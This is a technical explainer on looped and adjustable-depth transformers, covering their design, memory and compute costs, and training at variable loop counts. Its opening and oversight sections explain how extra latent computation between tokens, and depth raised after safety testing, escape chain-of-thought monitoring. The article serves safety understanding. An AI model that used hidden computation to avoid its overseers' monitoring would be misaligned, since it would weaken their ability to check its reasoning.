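# AI models whose depth can be changed after training, and what this means for oversight

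## Fixed depth, adjustable depth, and the other ways to spend more computation on an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, which process data through a stack of stages called layers. A model's depth is the number of layers the data goes through. In most models, depth is the same for every piece of text and doesn't change while the model is in use. Newer designs called looped transformers, or recurrent-depth models, send the data through some of the layers more than once. A few of them give usable output at several loop counts, so their operators can adjust the depth. These adjustable-depth models interest safety researchers because the extra computation produces no readable text, and because operators can increase the depth after safety testing.

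### One token through a small transformer

When a toy transformer with four layers receives the text "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. From then on, that vector is the token's hidden state. Real models use long vectors. Huginn, an experimental model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), uses 5,280 numbers per token.

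Each layer does two things to the hidden states. Its attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the state for "is" picks up something about "capital" and "France". Its feed-forward step then transforms each token's state separately. Both steps add their result to the state that came in. With X for the hidden states entering a layer, *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives the arithmetic as

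H = X + Attention(X)

X′ = H + FeedForward(H)

and X′ goes on to the next layer. (Real models also rescale the numbers at several points.) After layer four, a last step converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, most likely "Paris", and adds it to the text. Everything from looking up the vectors to producing the probabilities is one forward pass, and every further token needs another.

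Attention needs only two vectors from each earlier token at each layer, a key and a value, so the software keeps these in memory instead of recomputing all the earlier tokens on each pass. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on the earlier token, and the value is the information they take from it. The stored vectors make up the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of layers.

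Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a September 2026 example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, a model has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It first writes down 5 and 5, computes a product of 25, and then moves on to 3 and 7, which work. The model generates these steps one token at a time with ordinary forward passes, and later passes take the earlier steps as input.

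### What a model stores and what it computes

The numbers inside the attention and feed-forward steps are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they don't change when the model runs. A conventional transformer has separate weights for each layer and runs each layer once, so adding layers makes the model both larger to store and slower to run.

Looping pulls those two quantities apart. Suppose the toy model takes a hidden state through layers 1, 2 and 3, goes back to layer 2, runs layers 2 and 3 three times in all, and only then moves on to layer 4. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *The Specter Of Neuralese*, uses this example: the path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layer applications out of four layers' worth of weights. The number of applications is the effective depth:

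effective depth = layers run once + (layers in the loop × loop count)

For the toy model that is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small, freely downloadable model from July 2026, runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026, *Nanbeige 4.2-3B*). Raschka calculates that its layers take up about half the memory of 44 distinct layers but require about the same computation. The key-value cache is also about the same size as for 44 distinct layers, because the second pass processes different hidden states and produces different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size, but the model gained less from looping and they dropped the idea.

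Repeating only some of a model's layers adds less computation than repeating all of them. Running m of a model's N layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by about (N + m)/N (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026, *There Is No Free Loop*). A parameter count can therefore greatly understate how much a looped model computes. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about as much arithmetic as training a conventional model with 32 billion.

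### Why an ordinary model's depth stays put

A conventional model's layers can be looped after training, but the results are usually bad. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of middle layers in released models without retraining. With plain repetition, average accuracy over 16 tasks dropped further with each added loop, and at six loops it was 17.7 percentage points below where it started. They attribute this to the layers after the block, which learned to work on the output of a single pass through it and have never had to process the hidden states that six passes produce. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) offers much the same hypothesis.

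Chen and colleagues did get some gains, the largest being 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. But they had to shrink the change each repeat makes, so that several small steps ended near the point that one normal step approximates. This refines a calculation the model already performs and adds little real depth. In practice, training fixes a conventional model's depth, and a model works well at several depths only if it is trained to.

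### Three ways to spend more at run time

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. An operator can increase it in three main ways.

The oldest method in common use is to let the model write more. Each extra token of reasoning is another forward pass, and every later pass can build on it, so a shallow model can carry out a long calculation by writing down its partial results. Another method is to sample several answers and choose among them, for instance by taking the most common one. This gives the model more attempts without making any of them longer. Unlike these two methods, increasing depth changes the forward pass itself, so that each token gets more layer applications before the model writes the next one.

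Computation used for one of these options is unavailable for the others. In some of Sukthanker and Cameron's experiments, a 32-layer model ran eight of its layers twice, which took 1.25 times as much computation per token. With the same total computation, the model without the loop could have written an answer about a quarter longer. One option can also partly replace another. Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4, a looped model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 10 to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on several of Z.ai's own benchmarks. It attributes this to work moving from the text into the loops.

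The three methods differ in what they give a person to read. Longer reasoning produces a longer text, and sampling produces several ordinary texts. Extra depth adds no text and only changes the hidden state, and so perhaps the next token. Even when the reasoning is written out, as Raschka notes, nothing guarantees that a chain of thought faithfully describes what happened inside the model. OpenAI has also hidden most of it from users since its first reasoning model, so often only the developer can read it all. A looped model such as Huginn can still write a chain of thought like any other model, and Geiping and colleagues present depth as an addition to written reasoning and to larger parameter counts.

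### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

In a model with conventional fixed depth, every token goes through each layer once. The developer IQuest lists a coding model of this kind with 40 billion parameters and 80 layers.

A looped model with a fixed count repeats some or all of its layers, always the same number of times. IQuest also offers one, with the same 80 layers run twice. Two others are Nanbeige4.2-3B and GLM-5.4, which runs 28 layers twice.

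A looped model is an adjustable-depth model in the full sense if its operator can set the loop count. Huginn's developers varied the count at random during training, and the operator picks a number, such as 8, 32 or 64. The operator may be a company serving the model to customers or anyone who has downloaded the weights.

In the remaining arrangement, the model computes the number of loops for each token. A small trained component, called the halting head or exit gate, takes the hidden state after each loop and outputs a probability of stopping. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) explains the attraction, which is that a model could use two loops on an easy token and eight on a hard one. The best-known example is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Its gate can stop after any of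 four loops.

| Model | Distinct layers | Loop count | Effective depth | What sets the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B | 80 | 1 | 80 | No loop |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop | 80 | 2 | 160 | Developer, before training |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 | Developer, before training |
| Huginn | 8, of which 4 loop | Variable | 132 at 32 loops | Operator |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 1 to 4 | 48 to 192 | Exit gate |

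The division between operator-controlled and gate-controlled depth is less sharp than it appears in the table. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) considers the same Ouro models both with a loop count fixed in advance and with the gate controlling the count. Even then, the operator sets the probability threshold at which looping ends, and can lower it to save computation or raise it to get more loops.

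The distinction between looped and adjustable models is firmer, and it matters most for oversight. A looped model need not be adjustable. When Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati (2026) introduced *LoopFormer*, a looped model that accepts different compute budgets, they described earlier work as fixing the loop count in both training and use. Nanbeige4.2-3B shows how the two can be confused. Its configuration file contains a loop-count entry that anyone with the weights can edit, and a user who had been setting it above two asked the developers whether two was a real limit. They replied in *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, a thread on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, that they had trained small models from scratch with one, two and three loops. Three loops beat two, but by much less than two beat one, and made training less stable. They called the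 choice of two an efficiency trade-off. But because those were separate models, each trained with its own loop count from the start, their scores are weak evidence of how the released model would perform with the entry changed to three.

Effort settings can also be confused with depth controls. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, tried that model at its low, high and max effort levels, but these don't appear to change its depth. Z.ai describes two passes as a fixed part of the design, and Inc. Russia reports that the company is still only studying ways to give harder tasks more loops.

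### Where the idea came from

The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied one shared layer repeatedly, with an optional rule for stopping early at each token. From 2023, academic groups took up looped transformers for algorithmic problems. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) traces the development of these models from the work of Giannou and colleagues, who treated them as programmable computers, to the language models of 2025. Huginn, released early that year, was trained on 800 billion tokens of text. Ouro, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and several universities, followed in October and was trained on 7.7 trillion. More companies took up looping in 2026. Nanbeige released a small looped model in July, and in September a press report said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used looping, which has not been officially confirmed. Two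 more looped models were released in one week of November. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for every token. GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, according to *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (Mynavi News, 2026).

### Why overseers care

A common way to check a reasoning model for misbehaviour is to read its chain of thought, or have another model read it. This depends on the model putting its intermediate steps into words. Between one token and the next there are only hidden states, and the science of reading those is, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, still in its infancy. A deeper forward pass does more computation between tokens, whether the depth comes from distinct layers or repeated ones. If the operator can set the loop count, the model can also do more computation between tokens in use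 than it did when testers examined it.

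## How a looped transformer runs

Huginn is the easiest looped model to follow through a forward pass because Geiping and colleagues published its equations, code and training data. It has eight layers. The first two, called the prelude, turn the input tokens into vectors. The next four, the core, update a hidden state as many times as the operator chooses, using the same weights each time. The last two, the coda, turn the final state into next-token probabilities.

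### One forward pass through Huginn

With x for the input tokens and r for the loop count, the computation has four steps:

e = P(x)

s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is", which the software splits into five tokens. The prelude P converts them into e, which is five vectors of 5,280 numbers each. The hidden state starts as random noise, s₀, which is five more vectors of the same size drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The core R then runs r times, each time taking e and the current state and returning a new state. The coda C converts the last state into p, which gives a probability for each of the 65,536 tokens in Huginn's vocabulary.

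In each loop, the software first joins each token's vector from e to that token's current state, making 10,560 numbers. A trained matrix called the adapter reduces these to 5,280 again. The result goes through the four core layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step, as in any transformer. A final operation then rescales the output. The attention steps allow information to move between tokens on every loop.

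The core uses the same weights in every loop and receives no signal about which loop it is on. Geiping and colleagues tried giving it the loop number as an input, but the resulting models could not extrapolate.

With r loops, Huginn performs 2 + 4r + 2, or 4 + 4r, layer applications, which is 20 at four loops, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64. These figures measure the length of the computation. Huginn at 32 loops isn't equivalent to a model with 132 separate layers, because separate layers can each learn a different operation, while a loop repeats the same few. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), which compares a small looped model with a 12-layer conventional one, gives the same warning about its own layer counts.

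### Why each loop gets the input again

Huginn feeds e into the core on every loop, though a looped model could take the input only once, as its starting state. Geiping and colleagues explain the repeated input by analogy with gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function by repeating one small step and needs the data at every step.

An old method for finding square roots works the same way. To find the square root of 10, start from any positive guess s and repeatedly replace it with the average of s and 10/s. Starting from 1, the guesses are 5.5, 3.66, 3.20 and 3.16, the last of which is correct to two decimals. Starting from 20 takes one more step to reach the same answer. Every step uses the number 10, because the current guess alone doesn't determine which square root to find.

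The same logic applies to a model's loop. Suppose the input serves only as the starting state. If the loop settles on the same end point from any start, the input has no effect on that end point. If the end point does depend on the start, an error in the starting state can persist through every later pass. Supplying e at each pass lets the state settle on an end point that depends on the text and not on where the state began.

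The random start serves the same purpose. During training, the core has to produce useful states from many different starting points, so it can't rely on any one of them. Researchers call the desired property path independence. Geiping and colleagues checked for it by running the trained model on the same text from several random starts. The states followed similar trajectories. Adding fresh noise on every loop, as image-generating diffusion models do, didn't help in their preliminary experiments.

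Noise isn't essential to looping, though. *Looped GPT-BERT* starts its state at zero and adds the token vectors x to it before each pass through the shared layers F:

zₜ₊₁ = F(x + zₜ), with z₀ = 0

### Looping the middle or the whole stack

Huginn loops only its middle layers because earlier studies of conventional transformers found that the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable. The first layers convert text into an internal form and the last layers convert it back, each running only once however many times the middle layers loop.

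Nanbeige4.2-3B runs all 22 of its layers twice and has no separate opening or closing layers. Raschka points out that, unlike Huginn, it also doesn't receive the input again on each pass, so the second pass works only from the first pass's output. This probably matters less with two passes than with 32, because the starting state has little time to fade.

Most of the other recent models loop their middle layers. The layer counts below come from Raschka's *looped depth sharing*. Dory1.0 4B, a small model from the chip company NVIDIA, has a loop count that can change at run time, and the table gives the default.

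| Model | Opening layers | Shared layers | Closing layers | Loops | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 132 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 8 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 26 | 28 | 24 | 2 | 106 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 44 |

The choice has a large effect on the amount of computation. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers, so its loop raises the number of layer applications by 36%, while Nanbeige's raises it by 100%. Nanbeige's developers are moving away from looping the whole stack. They said on Hugging Face that version 4.5 will run some layers once and others two or more times, for about the same amount of computation as version 4.2.

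The order of the repeats can vary too. A four-layer model that loops its whole stack twice runs layers 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also tests models that repeat each layer before moving on, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Both orders apply a layer eight times, but only the first feeds the output of later layers back into earlier ones.

### What shared weights save, and what they don't

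Looping reduces the memory needed to store weights. Huginn's 3.5 billion weights take about 7 gigabytes at two bytes each. A conventional model with 132 separate layers, each the same size as Huginn's, would have about 50 billion weights and take about 100 gigabytes.

Reusing the same weights doesn't save computation. Huginn's core has about 1.5 billion weights, and at 32 loops each is used 32 times per token. The loops also can't run in parallel, because each depends on the result of the previous one. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) therefore describes the time spent in the shared block as growing in proportion to the loop count.

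Prompts add to the computation because their tokens also go through the loops. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) multiplies the layer applications per token by the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, Huginn needs 158,400 layer applications at 32 loops, five sixths of them for the prompt. The paper proposes running fewer loops on the prompt and keeping the full depth for the answer. Using four loops on the prompt and 32 on the answer would reduce the total to 46,400.

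Looping also enlarges the key-value cache, because by default each loop stores its own keys and values. When the model processes a later token, each loop looks up the entries that the same loop wrote for earlier tokens. *LoopKV* (2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B, the smaller Ouro model, which runs 24 layers four times, needs 768 kibibytes of cache per token, or 8 for each of its 96 layer applications. At 4,096 tokens the cache reaches 3 gibibytes, which is more than the model's weights take up at two bytes per weight.

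Users notice the slower speed and higher memory use. In the Hugging Face thread *Why is it much slower and much more memory hungry than slightly larger models*, Nanbeige's developers confirmed that looping with separate caches slows the model's writing. Halloran (2026) found in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* that the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory. Processing the prompt in pieces let a computer with 32 gibibytes of memory handle texts 2.7 times as long.

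Looping only part of the model limits how much the cache grows with each added loop. Koi-4B, an adjustable-depth model from *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), has six attention layers whose cache grows with the length of the text, and only three of them are inside the loop. A single pass needs six sets of keys and values, and four loops need 3 + (3 × 4) = 15. For a text of about 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 3 gibibytes with a single pass and 7.5 with four loops.

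Another remedy is to let all the loops share one cache, with each loop overwriting the entries of the one before. Later tokens then find only the final loop's keys and values. Nanbeige's developers dropped this idea, as described earlier, and other results are mixed:

- In Koi-4B, sharing lowered scores by 0 to 3% at four loops.
- Huginn did no worse on a conversation benchmark when it kept only four sets of entries per layer and reused them in rotation.
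- According to Raschka, Ouro's developers cut memory to a quarter with little loss while the model was writing, but they needed all four caches to process the prompt.
- *LoopKV* found that simply reusing the last loop's entries significantly reduced accuracy on several sets of tests.

Differences in training may explain part of this. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that training with random loop counts pushes the state towards a fixed point, where another loop barely changes it. Successive loops then produce nearly the same keys and values, so the loops can share one set. At eight loops, sharing cut cache memory by a factor of 5.2 without loss. Huginn and Koi-4B were trained at varying depths, while Nanbeige was always trained at two passes. Ouro fits this pattern less well.

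### When the loop explodes or stalls

Repeating an operation many times magnifies its flaws. If each loop makes the state slightly larger, the numbers soon become too large to use. If each loop makes the tokens' states slightly more alike, the differences between the tokens disappear. A model can also learn to ignore its loop, in which case extra loops have no effect.

Geiping and colleagues ran into the last two problems while training Huginn. In their first large run, the hidden states of different tokens quickly became almost perfectly correlated because each loop mixed the tokens further. The model then predicted the same state for every token in the text. For the second run, they changed the initial scaling and normalisation, and replaced a plain sum of e and s with the trained adapter. This fixed the correlation, but the model predicted equally well with one loop and with 32 because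 it had learned early in training not to use the incoming state. The third run succeeded with a lower learning rate (the size of the weight updates in training) and with normalisation both before and after each attention and feed-forward step. None of this had mattered in small models, where every normalisation method they tried worked.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, study the explosions with tools from control theory. They rewrite one loop as

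hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + F(hₜ, e)

Here h is the state, A is a matrix that sets how much of the old state carries over, B sets how much of the input enters, and F is what the attention and feed-forward steps contribute. Without F, the equation is simple enough to solve.

If the state were a single number, A would also be a single number, a, and each loop would multiply the state by a and add a fixed amount. If a is 1.1, looping multiplies the starting value by about 21 after 32 loops and about 446 after 64. If a is 0.9, only about 3% of the starting value remains after 32 loops, and the state settles at a level that the input determines. If a is exactly 1, the old state never fades, and every loop adds the same amount to it.

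For a full matrix, the spectral radius, which is the size of the largest eigenvalue, is roughly the factor by which each step of repeated multiplication eventually scales the state. In the simplified loop, the state settles if the spectral radius is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. Models that add the input to the state, as Huginn's first run did, have a spectral radius of exactly 1. Models that join the two vectors and pass them through a trained matrix, as the finished Huginn does, put no limit on it, so training can push it above 1. Prairie and colleagues tracked the spectral radius in test models without extra normalisation and found that it was 1 or more in the runs that failed and stayed below 1 in the runs that succeeded.

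Their model, Parcae, can't learn such values. Its A acts on each number in the state separately, multiplying it by

a = exp(−Δ · exp(v))

where training sets v and the positive step size Δ. Since exp(v) is always positive, a always lies between 0 and 1. Parcae also normalises the input e before adding it, which prevented sudden jumps in the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) late in training.

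Prairie and colleagues tested this at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. A looped model without safeguards trained successfully only at the lowest rate, one with Huginn's style of normalisation at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five. In another test, they turned a conventional model with 140 million parameters into a looped one. Its training failed at first, and constraining A was enough to fix it.

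This is good evidence that an unconstrained A causes explosions in small models; the largest Parcae model has 1.3 billion parameters. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the whole loop is stable, because it omits F, which contains nearly all of the model's layers. It also doesn't address stalling, since a model whose state stays within bounds can still learn to ignore that state, as Huginn's second run did. Stability is also in tension with the purpose of looping, because further loops can't do much with a state that has settled.

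Instability is milder in models with only a few loops. At three loops, Nanbeige's developers reported more frequent jumps in the loss.

### Looping over depth and looping over tokens

The loops described so far run over depth, meaning that a token's state goes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. A model can also loop over tokens, feeding the result of one forward pass into the next. Older recurrent neural networks did this by carrying a hidden state from word to word.

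Ordinary chatbots also loop over tokens, but this loop carries little information, because the only result that returns to the first layer is the token the model has just written. With Huginn's vocabulary, one token carries at most 16 bits. The hidden state from which the model computes that token has 5,280 numbers, which take more than 84,000 bits at 16 bits each.

The key-value cache passes hidden information from token to token, but only upwards. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a conventional model, a layer's result can reach only higher layers when the model processes later tokens. A chain of computation that stays entirely in hidden states therefore can't be longer than the model is deep, however long the text. To continue beyond that, the model has to write out an intermediate result as text. The same limit holds for a looped model that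 keeps a separate cache for each loop. At 64 loops, Huginn's hidden chains can run through at most 260 layer applications.

Two designs remove this limit by sending the hidden state back to the first layer. One is COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They built it on the small language model GPT-2. After reading a question, the model enters a latent mode, in which it uses the last layer's hidden state at one position as the input for the next, in place of a written word's vector. After these steps, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text. On a set of logic puzzles, Hao and colleagues varied the number of steps from zero to six, with each step doing work that the model would otherwise have written out. The latent steps leave no text, but they take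 up positions in the sequence, as words do. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) therefore groups COCONUT with written chains of thought rather than with looped models, as a method that adds computation along the sequence of tokens.

The other design is the full-bandwidth transformer. It writes a token at every step, as usual, but the next input combines that token's vector eₜ with the previous step's final hidden state hₜ₋₁:

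input = (W₁ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W₂ eₜ)

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. The extra computation is under 1% of a forward pass. The feedback runs from the first token of the answer to the last, so a four-layer model that writes 100 tokens could carry a hidden chain of computation through 400 layer applications.

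Wang and colleagues point out that this feedback doesn't lengthen the computation as a whole. A conventional four-layer model also applies 400 layers in sequence over 100 tokens, but it has to pass its result through a written token after every four. With feedback, the model passes its hidden state forward along with the text, and the hidden state can carry information that never appears in the text.

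Loops over tokens can also be unstable. A one-billion-parameter version of the model, trained on at most two linked passes, broke down when the feedback ran for longer. Including three linked passes in 3% of the training batches made it stable, and in a further test it stayed stable for 1,000 passes.

How an operator runs a looped model can blur the distinction between the two kinds of loop. Huginn normally starts every token from fresh noise. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, and the state settled one or two loops sooner, without retraining. A hidden chain of computation can then run from token to token through the whole answer, much as in a full-bandwidth transformer. A shared cache can also carry hidden computation between tokens, because the first loop on a new token can use keys and values from the last loop on earlier ones.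 So how long a looped model can compute without writing anything down depends not only on the loop count but also on where each token's state starts and which loops share a cache, both of which the operator can change after training.

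## Training a model to work at many depths

An operator can run any looped model for any number of loops, because the software only has to repeat the shared layers. The quality of the output depends mostly on the loop counts used in training.

### Why one loop count doesn't carry over to another

Suppose a loop has to raise one number in the hidden state by 12 before the closing layers can use it. If training always runs the loop three times, the loop can learn to add 4 each time. Running it twice then leaves the number 4 too low, and running it six times leaves it 12 too high. The loop could also learn to add half the remaining amount each time, adding 6, 3 and 1.5, with closing layers that can use any increase close to 12. Six runs would then add about 11.8, and sixty would add no more than 12. Both solutions work at three runs, and training only at three runs doesn't favour the second.

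*LoopFormer* gives much the same explanation for real models. A looped model trained at a single loop count breaks down when run for fewer or more loops because its hidden states are then unlike those it had in training.

Training can also fail at high loop counts. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary looped models from scratch, each at a single loop count, and tested them at that same count. The smaller models, with six layers and 127 million parameters, averaged 32.6 on six language tests at three loops, 31.5 at six and 30.2 at nine. The average for the larger models, with 12 layers and 318 million parameters, fell from 40.5 at three loops to 36.6 at six. At nine loops the larger model's training collapsed and produced nothing usable, and at 12 loops training collapsed for both sizes.

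These scores show that extra loops can make an ordinary looped model worse even when it trains at the higher loop count throughout. They don't measure what happens when an operator changes the loop count after training.

Fu and colleagues found two faults in the failing runs. The hidden state grew from loop to loop, the same explosion that Parcae's constraint prevents. The gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, also swung widely early in training. Every loop uses the same weights, so the contributions of all the loops add up in one gradient, and Fu and colleagues hypothesize that this accumulation caused the swings.

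Their stabilised model, the Fully Looped Transformer, differs from an ordinary looped model in two ways and adds no weights. First, each loop's output goes to every layer of the next loop, rather than only the first layer. Second, that output enters through the attention step. Normally, each token's current hidden state supplies a query, a vector that is compared with the keys of earlier tokens. From the second loop on, the query comes from the previous loop's output, while the keys and values still come from the current loop. The attention step returns a weighted average of the current values, so an oversized number in the previous loop's output can influence how much each value counts, but it can't pass directly into the new state.

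With both changes, the larger model scored 39.9 at three loops, 41.4 at six and 41.7 at nine, and it trained stably at 12. Neither change was enough alone. A version that added the old output directly to every layer collapsed, and so did some versions that used the attention method only in the first layer. Supplying the input again on every loop, as Huginn does, is a simpler fix that solved most of the problem. Larger models with that fix scored 41.5, 40.2 and 41.0 at three, six and nine loops and failed only at 12. Fu and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of about a point between the two fixes may be noise.

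Fu and colleagues also tested changing the number of loops after training. They took stabilised models trained at 3, 6, 9 or 12 loops and ran each at 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Models trained at 9 or 12 loops improved steadily as the count rose towards the training count. Past the training count, scores fluctuated. A stabilised model trained at a fixed count can therefore be run somewhat below its training depth, but its results above that depth are unpredictable. Fu and colleagues suggest that reliable adjustment may require training at varying counts.

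### Huginn's recipe: a random loop count at every step

Huginn's training does this. For each small batch of text, Geiping and colleagues draw a loop count r in two stages:

τ ~ N(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = ½

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

The first line draws a number τ from a normal distribution, and e^τ becomes the target for that batch. About two thirds of the targets lie between 17 and 47. The second line draws a random whole number from around the target, and the added 1 guarantees at least one loop. The loop counts average about 32. Most are lower, but a long tail of much higher counts raises the average. By this formula, about 6% of batches run for more than 64 loops, about 0.15% for more than 128, and about 0.1% for four or fewer.

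The model then runs r loops, the coda makes its prediction, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of that final prediction. Written as a formula, training minimises

L(θ) = E over texts x, E over counts r ~ Λ, of loss(prediction for x after r loops)

where θ stands for the weights and Λ for the distribution of loop counts. A loop that adds 4 every time would now do badly in nearly every batch, while one that covers half the remaining distance would do well in most of them.

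Every text in a small batch gets the same count, and so do the batches that other processors are handling at that moment. Otherwise, processors with shorter runs would sit idle until the longest run finished.

Long runs take a lot of memory to train on. To compute the gradient, training works backwards from the prediction error through every layer application, using intermediate results saved from the forward run. With Huginn's four-layer core, a run of 100 loops would require saving results for 400 layer applications. Geiping and colleagues therefore work backwards through only the last eight loops, or 32 layer applications, however long the run was. The prelude still learns on every training step because its output e enters each of those eight loops.

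Truncation also reduces the arithmetic. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, estimate that a forward run takes about two operations per weight and token, and a forward and backward run about six. Without truncation, 32 loops would take 32 × 6 = 192 operations per token for each weight in the core. With truncation, 24 loops run forward only and 8 run both forward and backward, which takes (24 × 2) + (8 × 6) = 96 operations, half as many.

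The drawback of truncation is that, in a run of 32 loops, no weight update takes into account how the third loop affected the answer. Training only improves what the last eight loops do with the state they receive. Because all loops share the same weights, this also changes the early loops. Truncation probably favours a general-purpose step that improves whatever state it is given, and makes it harder to learn a procedure whose early steps help only much later. In small models, Geiping and colleagues found that a fixed window of eight loops worked as well as a window of random length.

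The distribution also gives a rough idea of which loop counts an operator can trust. A setting of 64 loops is well within the range Huginn trained on, but the model almost never trained with more than 128 loops or with four or fewer. In a survey of the large looped models, Sukthanker and Cameron say that extra loops help within the range of depths used in training. McLeish and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how best to build models that can go deeper at run time to solve harder problems than those in their training data.

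Random counts may also reduce quality somewhat at any one setting. Sukthanker and Cameron found small differences when they trained small looped models, with 113 million parameters, from scratch. One that always made two passes reached a loss of 3.289 on unseen text, where lower is better. One trained at random depths reached 3.318 when run at two passes, slightly worse than the 3.308 of a model with no loop.

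### LoopFormer: short runs that imitate long ones

LoopFormer instead gives each loop two extra numbers as input: its position in the run, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the size of the step it should take. If the steps are equal, each is 1/8 in an eight-loop run and 1/4 in a four-loop run, where the loops start at positions 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. To raise a number by 12, for example, each loop could add 1.5 in the eight-loop run or 3 in the four-loop run, and both runs would reach the same result.

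A small network converts the two numbers into scaling factors. Some adjust the normalisation inside the layer, and others multiply what the attention and feed-forward steps add to the hidden state.

In training, each batch goes through the model twice. One run uses the maximum number of loops, L. The other uses a random smaller number, with the run divided at random into steps of different sizes. The total loss is

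loss = loss(full run) + 0.1 × loss(short run) + 0.1 × ‖h_full − h_short‖²

The last part, called the consistency term, measures the distance between the final hidden states of the two runs. It treats the full run's state as a constant, so it pulls the short run towards the full one and never the reverse. With a maximum of eight loops, the short run averages four, so training performs about 50% more loops than for an ordinary eight-loop model.

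Geiping and colleagues found that giving Huginn's core the loop number prevented it from extrapolating. This is compatible with LoopFormer's design because LoopFormer isn't meant to extrapolate. Every run ends at position 1, and the operator can choose any number of loops up to a maximum of L.

The main experiment compares models with three distinct layers looped up to eight times, all trained on 25 billion tokens. In the table, the first number in each cell is perplexity on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The second number is average accuracy, in percent, on ten reasoning and language tests.

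| Model | 8 loops | 4 loops | 2 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopFormer | 10.28 / 44.8 | 11.12 / 43.7 | 14.30 / 40.4 |
| Plain loop with early exit | 11.60 / 42.9 | 11.66 / 42.6 | 12.61 / 41.0 |
| Early exit with consistency term | 11.56 / 43.3 | 12.00 / 41.1 | 15.07 / 38.6 |
| Early exit with consistency term and loop position | 10.70 / 44.0 | 12.18 / 41.5 | 15.79 / 37.6 |
| Plain loop, fixed at 8 | 10.91 / 42.9 | | |
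| Loop with position, fixed at 8 | 10.38 / 44.7 | | |
| No loop, same number of layer applications | 9.49 / 45.3 | 9.98 / 44.9 | 11.13 / 42.7 |

At eight loops, LoopFormer does at least as well as the models built for exactly eight, although its training used more computation. At four loops, it clearly beats the other adjustable models. At two loops, the plain early-exit model is better on both measures, but that model improves very little between four loops and eight. Its hidden states barely change in the later loops, while LoopFormer's keep changing until near the end.

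The step size seems to be the important addition in LoopFormer, which makes sense because a loop's position alone doesn't determine how far the loop should go. The consistency term doesn't explain LoopFormer's advantage by itself. Adding it to a plain loop made the short runs worse, and so did combining it with the loop's position.

The comparison includes results for the fixed-count models only at eight loops, so the claim that they break down at other loop counts relies on earlier studies.

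LoopFormer's operator can also choose how to divide the run into steps. At four loops, every division takes the same amount of computation, but perplexity varied by about 1.4 and accuracy by about 1.3 points. The best divisions took large steps early and small steps late. In a model with two layers and six loops, the gap in perplexity was nearly 3. The loop count therefore doesn't fully describe how someone is running a model of this kind.

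### Converting a model that already exists

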